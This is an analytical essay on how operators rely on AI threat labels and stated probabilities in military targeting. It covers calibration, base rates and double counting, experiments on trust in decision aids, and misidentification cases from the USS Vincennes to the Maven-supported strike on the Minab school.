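People's attitudes to AI may matter as well as their knowledge. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which 295 people judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, using guidance that was right half the time. The research team included members of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Among participants who believed the guidance came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Attitudes to AI made no such difference among participants who believed the guidance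 came from human experts. An officer who volunteers to use a new targeting system out of enthusiasm may therefore need more supervision than a sceptical colleague.

### When people ignore good advice

People also make mistakes by trusting machines too little. People who show algorithm aversion reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

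Suppose that, out of 100 people, an operator would judge 80 correctly from the video and the system would label 90 correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If she always ignores the labels, she makes 20 mistakes. If she always follows them, she corrects 18 of those but makes 8 new ones, leaving 10. The 8 new mistakes may include civilians she would have spared without the labels. Ideally, she would accept the 18 corrections and reject the 8 errors.

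Doctors in emergency departments also make urgent decisions with incomplete information. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to work through 12 timed cases and decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians had no AI support in some cases. In others, a display summarised the patient's information, and in the rest it also showed a recommendation after the case description ended. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

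Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the information and recommendations as with no support. The difference between showing both and showing the information alone was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendations caused the improvement.

Clinicians also left many of their own mistakes uncorrected. In 66 decisions, a clinician saw a correct recommendation after choosing a wrong answer. The clinician changed the answer in 15 and kept it in 51. In only two cases, a clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong recommendation. Twelve of the 35 clinicians said they had ignored the recommendations. One surgeon objected that they knew how their colleagues had trained but not how the AI had. That objection is reasonable without evidence about the system's accuracy, even if acting on it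 sometimes leads to worse decisions.

Soldiers can be sceptical too. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot*, an experiment on target engagement, gave participants 54 rounds of up to 20 seconds each and warned them that their instructions might be wrong. The army participants preferred instructions from a human, and less experienced users ignored all instructions and engaged targets as they saw fit. Whether they under-used good advice depends on how often the instructions were right, but their behaviour suggests that inexperienced people won't always defer to a machine. People who received instructions from the computer were also less accurate and less aware of the situation, so their reluctance may have had some basis.

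### Comparing data with labels directly

The order in which an operator sees the evidence and the label probably affects how much she relies on the label. Under time pressure, people seem to stick more to whichever judgement came first. Mastrianni and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments on time pressure. When people saw a machine's prediction first, those with less time were less likely to adjust enough if it was wrong. People with less time were also more likely to keep their own answer when they received advice after answering.

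In the experiments with simulated drones and aircraft, participants judged the images themselves before receiving any advice, so each person's answer from the data alone can be compared with their answer after the label. In the rooftop example, the word "hostile" appears together with the man. The operator never forms an opinion without the label, and afterwards she may be unable to tell whether it influenced her. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite research in which people accepted less advice, right or wrong, when they had to make a provisional decision first. The drone and aircraft experiments may therefore understate the effect of a label that is present from the start.

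The medical experiment comes closer to testing information on its own, but its information display also labeled vital signs as normal or abnormal. The display with recommendations added a risk score, whose effects need to be considered separately. The condition with no AI support was the closest to raw data. The odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with the information display as with no AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the odds to a near doubling.

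None of these experiments gives one group of trained military operators raw data and another group the same data with a threat label from the start. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar design for a civilian task, dividing 100 people into five groups of 20. One group solves puzzles unaided, and another also sees an AI's predicted answer, which is right 60% of the time. This lets researchers measure separately how often people agree with correct predictions and how often they recover from incorrect ones.

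A military version of the experiment could show operators the same clips with and without labels, and count the civilians they attack separately from the fighters they miss. Most of the labels would have to be right, since people may be less vigilant with a reliable system than with one that fails constantly. If 10% were wrong, an operator who watched 50 labeled clips would see only five errors, so researchers would need many operators to measure how often people catch them.

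## What a stated probability changes

If the screen shows "Hostile, 87%" instead of "Hostile", the operator can at least see that the identification may be wrong. She also seems to regain some of the judgement, since she can decide whether 87% is enough. Krüger and Kratzke (2009), in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification*, argue that people who receive an identification from software need to know how far they can rely on it before they act. A stated probability seems to give them this information, but whether it does depends on how the developers produced the number and where the force uses it.

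### What 87% can mean

Classification software first produces a raw score, which developers can easily rescale to run from 0 to 100. The result looks like a probability, but rescaling only preserves the order of the scores. A man who scores 87 resembles the combatants in the training examples more than a man who scores 60 does, but the share of combatants among men who score 87 may be higher or lower than 87%. Abraham's account doesn't show that a Lavender rating of 87 meant an 87% chance of being a militant.

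To check a score's accuracy, testers have to establish who the scored people really were. They take many people who scored about 87 and count how many were combatants. If 174 out of 200 were, the system is well calibrated at that score, meaning the stated probability matches how often the label is correct. (With only 200 cases, the true rate could still be about five percentage points higher or lower.) If only 120 were combatants, developers can correct the display so that the same score appears as 60%.

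Good calibration doesn't show that a system can tell people apart. If 2% of the men in a town are combatants, software that displays "2%" beside every man is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone identify which men are combatants.

The operator wants the probability that this man is a combatant, given everything anyone knows about him. A calibrated 87% is the share of combatants among all the men with his score, and she may see something that sets him apart from most of them. Suppose 100 men have this score, and 10 are standing next to a water tank. Of those 10, 4 are combatants and 6 are civilians doing repairs. Of the other 90, 83 are combatants. The 87% is correct for the whole group, but the chance is 40% for a man beside a tank and 92% for the rest. If the software doesn't account for water tanks, the operator has to make this adjustment herself, and she probably has no figures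 to help her.

A single probability also doesn't show why the system is uncertain. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) lists four problems in combining evidence about a target. The evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object, the sources may conflict, and the target's true identity may be missing from the list of possibilities. A transferable belief model can leave some belief uncommitted when the evidence doesn't support one identity over another. An ordinary probability can't, so "50%" could mean that the system has almost no information about a man or that it has strong evidence on both sides. The operator needs to keep looking in the first case and find out which source is wrong in the second.

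Evidence attached to the wrong person is particularly dangerous in the rooftop case, as it was when Lavender's targets had given away their phones. If the man goes downstairs and his brother comes up a minute later, tracking software may show the man's 87% next to his brother.

### When a calibrated number stops being accurate

Calibration depends on the conditions of the test. Suppose developers tested their software on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, and 87% of the people with a certain score were combatants. The odds that a person was a combatant were 1 to 1 before scoring and about 6.7 to 1 at that score, so the score multiplies the odds by about 6.7. The force then uses the software in a town where one man in ten is a combatant. The odds there start at 1 to 9, and the same score raises them to about 6.7 to 9, a probability of 43%. The screen still shows 87% unless someone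 corrects it.

Correcting the stated probability requires an estimate of what share of people in the town are combatants, and staff may disagree about that. The corrected figure is 26% if they assume 5%, and 63% if they assume 20%. The developers can't settle that disagreement by improving how the software analyses video.

This correction also assumes that combatants and civilians look the same in the new town as they did in the test, which is often false. In a farming district, men may carry long tools at dusk, and where there is no working police force, many civilians may keep rifles. Fighters may also stop carrying weapons openly or switching phones if they learn that this attracts attention, and civilians will then make up more of the people who still do those things. A stated probability that was accurate at first could therefore be badly wrong within months, even if the software hasn't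 changed.

Weapons developers have a similar problem when they measure how accurate bombs are. Their usual measure, circular error probable, is the radius of a circle within which half the bombs land. *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2024) gives a figure of 30 feet for unguided bombs around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. But that figure came from low-altitude peacetime training, while aircraft in the war bombed from medium and high altitude.

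Chapa argues that commanders need to know a bomb's average accuracy, and also the conditions in which it may miss and where it might then fall. He applies the same requirement to deep learning, the type of machine learning behind most modern image recognition, and thinks it demands more of commanders there. They can use a laser-guided missile well without understanding optics, but he thinks practice with a deep-learning tool won't teach them to predict its failures unless they also learn something about how it works. This is plausible for failures that commanders rarely see in training. But the operator in the roof case also needs to know that the developers tested her system on a sample that was half combatants, and she couldn't learn that by studying how neural networks work in general.

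### Counting the same video twice

Even if the number is accurate, the operator has to combine it with what she sees. Suppose that before anyone looks at the video, the man is equally likely to be a combatant or a civilian. The software finds that the video favours "combatant" by 4 to 1, so it displays 80%. The operator then watches the same video. The object looks like a rifle to her too, and without the software, her impression would also favour "combatant" by 4 to 1.

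If she treats her impression as a second, independent sign, she multiplies the odds again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%. The chance that the man is a civilian seems to have fallen from 1 in 5 to 1 in 17, although nobody has any new evidence. If her commander then watches the clip and does the same, he reaches 64 to 1, or more than 98%. Few people do this arithmetic explicitly, but someone who thinks "the computer says so, and I can see it too" is reasoning the same way.

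She can still add information by looking for herself. For example, she may notice how the man holds the object, which the software didn't analyse. If this multiplies the odds that he is a combatant by 1.5, given everything already in the score, the odds become 6 to 1, or 86%. To work this out, she would have to separate what she noticed from what the software had already used, and she can't do that from a percentage alone.

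The same problem arises when the operator disagrees with the software. Suppose the 80% came entirely from software mistaking the pipe for a rifle, and the operator can see water dripping from one end. She should discard the software's figure and start again, rather than settle on one between it and her own, because it depends on a mistake she has found.

Expectations can also be counted twice. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian defence research, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. Instructions that described a general threat made them more likely to report hostile contacts and slightly more likely to mistake friends or neutrals for enemies. Such a warning can be a good reason to be more suspicious. But if the software has already raised a man's score because he lives in a dangerous district,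 an operator who raises it again because of her briefing has counted the district twice.

Double counting can also spread through a network. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes how forces exchange final identifications over data links such as Link 16, a NATO radio network. The receiving unit can't examine the basis for an identification, so the paper recommends sending the source data instead. If one ship labels an aircraft hostile because of a single radar reading and a second ship repeats the label, a commander who receives both reports may think the ships identified the aircraft independently.

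The paper also discusses exchanging likelihoods, which express how strongly a piece of evidence supports each possible identity. In the roof case, a display could show "this video favours combatant by 4 to 1" instead of "80%". The operator could then supply her own starting odds for the town, and the display would warn her more clearly that the figure came from the video she was about to watch.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough?

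A dispute in the philosophy of science bears on whether giving the operator a probability also gives them back the judgement. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought that people should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

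Rudner's argument fits the bare label "hostile" well, because whoever set the decision threshold accepted the hypothesis "this man is hostile" for everyone who scores above it. They may have chosen the threshold only because it gave the highest overall accuracy in testing. But maximising accuracy treats labelling a civilian hostile and missing a fighter as equally bad, which is a value judgement.

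Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey pointed out that people may use the same hypothesis in many decisions, with different consequences if it is wrong, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all.

A good argument for showing the operator a probability is that she can choose a different cut-off for each decision, whereas a bare label forces the same cut-off on all of them. She might keep the camera on a man at 30%, warn a patrol to avoid his street at 60%, and still refuse to attack at 87%. How high the probability would have to be to justify an attack is a separate question.

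Rudner anticipated this answer in 1953. A scientist who reports a probability of 87% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 87%, and that hypothesis could also be wrong. She has to decide when she has checked it enough, which again depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In the roof case, developers decided which people to test the system on, whether a police officer counted as a combatant, and how large a calibration error they would tolerate. A five-point error might be unimportant in software that sorts holiday photographs but quite serious in software that helps select people to kill.

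A defender of Jeffrey can say that being 87% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. A person can have a degree of belief without first deciding to adopt it. This is a reasonable defence of an individual scientist, but it works less well for a targeting system. The number appears on the screen because an organisation tested the software, judged its figures good enough and released it. The people who made that judgment accepted the figures, and they had to decide how good the figures needed to be.

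Philosophers have since applied Rudner's argument to machine learning. In *Values and Inductive Risk in Machine Learning Modelling* (2021), Koray Karaca argues that developers of software that sorts cases into two classes have to make social value judgements when they decide how heavily to penalise each type of error during training. These judgements can therefore affect the score itself, before anyone chooses a threshold.

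Suppose developers don't want to miss combatants, so they train the software to treat each combatant in the examples as if he were five. If the software learns this perfectly, it will multiply everyone's odds of being a combatant by five. A man whose real chance is 50% will appear as 83%, and one who appears as 87% will have a real chance of 57%. Recalibration can remove the distortion, but an operator who sees an uncorrected 87% has no way to know that it already reflects the developers' concern about missing combatants. If she lowers her own standard because she shares that concern, she counts it twice.

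"Hostile, 87%" also differs from the kind of report Jeffrey had in mind, because the word "hostile" already expresses acceptance of the classification. "87% combatant, 13% civilian" gives the same number without the verdict. The two displays are mathematically equivalent, but an operator may respond differently when she sees the word "civilian".

Her orders also affect how much judgement she can exercise when she is given a probability instead of a label. If her commander has authorised attacks on anyone above 85%, then "87%" has the same effect as a bare label, because the commander has already weighed the harm of a mistaken attack against the harm of a missed threat for every man she will see. She can use the number to make her own decision if she has real discretion and enough time.

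### Experiments on showing reliability

Researchers have tested whether people rely on an aid more appropriately when they know how reliable it is. The most relevant experiments concern a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft, a missing reply doesn't prove that the target is an enemy, so the soldier has to judge how likely that is.

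In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people use a simulated version of this device and told half of them how reliable it was. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves, and those who were told it trusted and relied on the device more appropriately.

Wang and colleagues measured reliance by how readily each participant fired when unsure, which psychologists call response bias. They could calculate the ideal bias for each condition from the proportion of enemies and the points that participants gained or lost for each result. A participant whose bias differed from the ideal was relying on the device too much or too little. The measure is precise, but it depends on the points. If the researchers had made the penalty for shooting a friend ten times as large, the ideal participant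 would have fired less often, and some participants whose reliance had looked appropriate would have seemed too trusting. Rudner's judgement about the seriousness of errors is therefore part of the standard for deciding whether a stated probability has "improved" reliance.

Participants in this experiment received one general reliability figure, such as a manufacturer might supply. A display can instead show reliability with each identification. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) compared displays that combined the identity and its reliability in one symbol with displays that showed them separately. It also compared a pie chart with a mesh that broke up as reliability fell. People relied on the aid more appropriately when identity and reliability appeared together, and they told enemies from friends better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment,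 which used still images, the mesh had an advantage only at lower reliability levels.

These results suggest that people use reliability information better when they can't easily look at the label without it. A newer military study, *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025), had a similar result. It tested two ways of showing the probability that software had identified a target correctly on a digital map. One printed the probability in a label, and the other revealed it when the user moved the cursor over a dot. Users understood the situation better with the printed label, partly because they didn't have to do anything to see the number. But the study had few users, and understanding a situation better doesn't always lead to better decisions.

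*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) provides some of the best evidence for showing confidence case by case. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid that helped pilots detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw continual updates of its confidence. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working.

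A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft getting worse and try something else, so a low confidence figure prepares her to change her response. The operator in the roof case can't take back a missile she has fired at the man when she sees the pipe. An updated confidence figure could still help her before she fires, especially if it falls as the light fades and she has time to wait.

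People also respond to the source of the number. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people a target-detection task with an imperfect aid. The aid appeared as either an expert or a novice and had a confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. People were more willing to follow the expert aid when its confidence was high. That makes sense if the description is accurate. But if a military presents a system as exceptionally advanced, operators may give its 87% more weight than the test results justify.

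### When the number didn't help

Some experiments have found little or no benefit. Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (2019) asked people to judge whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. An automated aid that was right 93% of the time gave them its answer and the strength of its evidence. The researchers presented that strength in several formats, including a raw value, a likelihood ratio and a confidence rating. The aid improved people's judgements, but the format made no detectable difference, and people did worse than if they had combined their own evidence with the aid's optimally.

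This weakens the case for showing "4 to 1" instead of "80%". A likelihood ratio is the right quantity for combining pieces of evidence mathematically, but people looking at a screen generally don't do that. Trained military operators might make better use of it, but they would also face a harder problem than the participants, who judged dots, because the base rate of threats changes from town to town.

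Knowing when to trust an AI may not improve a person's decisions if they have little information of their own. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Showing the AI's confidence helped people trust it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but didn't make their final predictions more accurate. When the AI's confidence was low, the participants often had no better information to use instead. An operator who sees "Hostile, 55%" over a grainy video may likewise know that she shouldn't rely on the label but still be unable to tell a rifle from a pipe. Unlike the participants, she can usually decline to act, and a low number may give her a good reason to do so.

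All of these benefits depend on the number being roughly right. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues found that inaccurate confidence figures made people rely on the AI less appropriately and led to worse decisions, and that people found it hard to notice the figures were wrong. In a second experiment, telling participants how well calibrated the AI was helped them recognise the problem, but they then trusted the AI too little, and their decisions didn't improve.

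A warning such as "these probabilities may be too high in this area" could have a similar effect on the operator. She would know that 87% was too high without knowing whether the real figure was 80% or 43%, and she might ignore the software even when it was right. A corrected number would be more useful, but to produce one, the force has to find out how often the software is wrong in that area by establishing who the people it labelled really were.

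## What happened when targets were wrongly identified

Armed forces rarely learn who everyone they attacked was. But after a few disastrous mistakes, investigators have reconstructed what the people involved saw, who called the target an enemy, and who could have noticed the error. In some of these cases a machine supplied the wrong label, while in others people misidentified the target even though the machines had recorded correct information.

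### An airliner taken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew knew that Iran had F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas.

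The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, found from the ship's recordings that the aircraft had climbed steadily along a civilian air route while its transponder sent a civilian code. It was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired. But crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 descending towards them.

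The label "F-14" started when a crew member checked the aircraft's transponder and briefly got a reply in a mode that military aircraft use. He had left his equipment set to the airport at Bandar Abbas after the airliner had moved on, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. After the crew heard "F-14" over the ship's internal voice circuits, some of them interpreted later readings to fit it. Fogarty's report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

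The crew had several chances to catch the mistake. One man looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it, perhaps because it had left 27 minutes late. Someone else warned that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the warning. The correct altitude was also available, but not on the large screens in front of him. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, somebody had to call up its altitude on a small readout and compare it with an earlier figure, so Rogers relied on what people told him.

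Later analysts have suggested that the software contributed too. Two ships had tracked the airliner under different numbers. Aegis kept one number for it, and the other was then reassigned to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and it attributed the false reports to stress and expectation. It also found that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had, and the Navy punished nobody. These findings probably understate the role of the design, because Aegis recorded the correct altitude but didn't display it where Rogers could see it.

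### Allied aircraft classified as missiles

In the Patriot cases of 2003, the software mislabelled the aircraft. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed it was heading for them.

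The battery's crew sent the aircraft an electronic challenge and got no answer. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The lack of an answer was weak evidence that the aircraft was an enemy, but it left the crew without the one signal that would have contradicted the screen. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the aircraft's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

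The board also criticised the classification criteria, which covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. Training had taught the soldiers to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Their communications with headquarters were poor, so they could not easily ask whether anyone else had identified the aircraft.

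Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system showed a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officers in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" without realising that the system was in auto-fire mode, and it launched by itself. If that is right, the officers' acceptance of the label triggered an attack before anyone had decided to fire.

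A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. The base-rate problem applied here too, because real missiles were rare and the units had millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two allied aircraft.

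Crews could have checked the Patriot label by waiting, asking headquarters or questioning whether Iraq had such a missile. Each check would have taken time, and if the label had been right, the crew could have been killed during the delay. This makes the mistake easier to understand than the one on the Vincennes, where the contrary evidence was a number on the crew's own consoles.

### A white Toyota in Kabul

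On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the military was expecting another attack. It had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

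Ahmadi drove one, and analysts watched him for about eight hours as he ran errands for work. They saw him stop at a building they associated with Islamic State, collect a bag and load containers into the car. The bag was a laptop bag, and the containers, which the analysts took for explosives, held water for his family and neighbours.

Public accounts don't mention any software that labelled Ahmadi hostile. People did that themselves while watching ordinary video of him running errands. The errands were very little evidence that he was a threat, because an aid worker is at least as likely as a bomber to drive from place to place with containers in his car. But each one seemed to confirm what the analysts already suspected, and by the end of the day they had a long list of behaviour that looked suspicious because of the original tip.

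General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the attack a "righteous strike". The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published an investigation. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case. He found no violation of the law and attributed the deaths to mistakes in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child at the house, although Said thought someone watching live could easily have missed it.

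General Said recommended assigning someone in the room to challenge the team's assumptions. The analysts could check the video as often as they liked, but they had all already explained it the same way. In December the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

### The Maven Smart System

American forces now use much more software to identify targets. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the project's two main parts: computer vision, which detects people, vehicles and other objects in images, and a single display that combines different kinds of intelligence.

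Palantir's display, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals. According to Military Times, it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. One program can therefore supply nearly every kind of output in the roof case, so someone who knows only that an officer "used Maven" can't tell whether she saw a photograph, a label or a recommendation.

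Accounts of what the language model Claude does inside Maven also differ. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more modest role, scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Ranking targets comes close to recommending them. Summarising documents sounds like giving information, but a summary can mislead an officer if, for example, it describes a site as a naval base and leaves out that the source is twelve years old.

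Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures may be out of date, and they measure recognition of things in images, so they are weak evidence about attacks on fixed buildings that are already on a list. Military Times also reports that an experimental Air Force system from 2021 was right about 25% of the time while rating its confidence at 90%, an extreme case of the poor calibration described in the previous section.

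In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and funding. Brian Hudson writes in his commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the United States carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Other death tolls are lower, including the 157 reported by a United Nations inquiry.

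The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The two shared a compound in 2013, but by 2016 Iran had put up a barrier between them and built the school its own entrance. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a satellite analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school had a website, social media accounts and entries in Iranian business listings. In December 2025, weeks before the war, satellite images showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard.

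American target records still described the site as military. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Accounts differ on the label. Newser, summarising the Washington Post, says the building was listed as a factory, while later accounts describe it as a Revolutionary Guard or naval facility. In either case, people had apparently categorised the site years earlier, and the category stayed in the database after the site changed.

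At least one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but the note was stored in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The Decoder and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The American military therefore had information that contradicted the label, but the people who approved the strike apparently never saw it.

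They may have seen a different warning, as three sources told CNN in July that the platform for developing targets contained alerts that intelligence was years old and needed rechecking. According to the fuller account in Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a senior officer had to approve such a target before it could join the strike list. The sources said senior commanders set the alerts aside to save time. Analysts were rushing to update thousands of records and began with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces, so they updated fixed sites later or not at all.

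These alerts are a real example of a display that shows people how far to trust a label. They gave a correct reason for doubt instead of a percentage. If the sources are right, the alerts didn't help because commanders had decided that the drawbacks of acting on them were too great. The Central Command team responsible for limiting civilian harm might have objected, but it had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

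### Whether AI contributed at Minab

More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so whether a human had verified it. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent similar questions.

Six days after the House letter, Albergotti reported for the news site Semafor that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the humans who maintained the target lists. A fixed compound like this one would have been on a list the military had built over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

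Bloomberg later obtained a more complicated account from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

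Both accounts can be true. People supplied the wrong label, and others may have failed to check it, an error of omission, because they thought the software already had. Even if Palantir's reply is accurate, it doesn't show that the company's product had no effect on whether people checked the label. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine old intelligence, which suggests that the missing check was technically possible.

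Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If staff were waiting for software to flag old data, and the targeting platform did flag it, then either they were using different programs or the people who saw the alerts were not the ones who relied on Maven. Only the full investigation could settle this.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the site. The New Indian Express, also drawing on Bloomberg, stresses that nothing published shows an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. The recommendation could have repeated what was already in the database. An officer who saw both the database entry and the recommendation might then have treated them as separate evidence, when both came from the same old human judgement.

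Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can process far more information than analysts. A test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gives some reason for doubt. The Bulgarian article *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели* says Vals gave simulated targeting tasks to models from eight companies. Many of the models regularly identified the Minab school as a military target from satellite images taken in 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often. Anthropic responded that such uses break its rules and that the test measured image recognition and had no bearing on any real operation. Identifying the school from an image is also harder than the task Albergotti had in mind, because software with internet access could have found the school's website. Still, newer images alone might not have corrected the label if the software analyzing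 them made the same mistake.

### The unpublished investigation

Within two weeks, investigators reached a preliminary finding that the United States had struck the school, according to March reports by The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026) and other outlets. The Pentagon then appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate. Central Command received the findings in April and did not release them, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

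Cohen also reports that military analysts usually assess the damage from an attack in three stages, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a broad review of all the relevant intelligence. One official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace this review, while another source said that the two could have run side by side. Some of his sources said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them to avoid further mistakes.

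On 13 July, lawmakers again demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had still not published the findings by 23 October, so the questions Congress asked in March about AI and human verification have no official answer.

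A fact-finding mission backed by the United Nations found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd. Its report is not binding.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Investigators can reconstruct a single attack in detail, but they need data on many attacks to find out whether a system makes mistakes more common. In an investigation published by Airwars and The Intercept on 18 November 2026, Namir Shabibi tries to do this for Maven's early years. Shabibi takes the date when the software reached American forces in Somalia, December 2017, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures,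 to which the table adds deaths per 100 strikes.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

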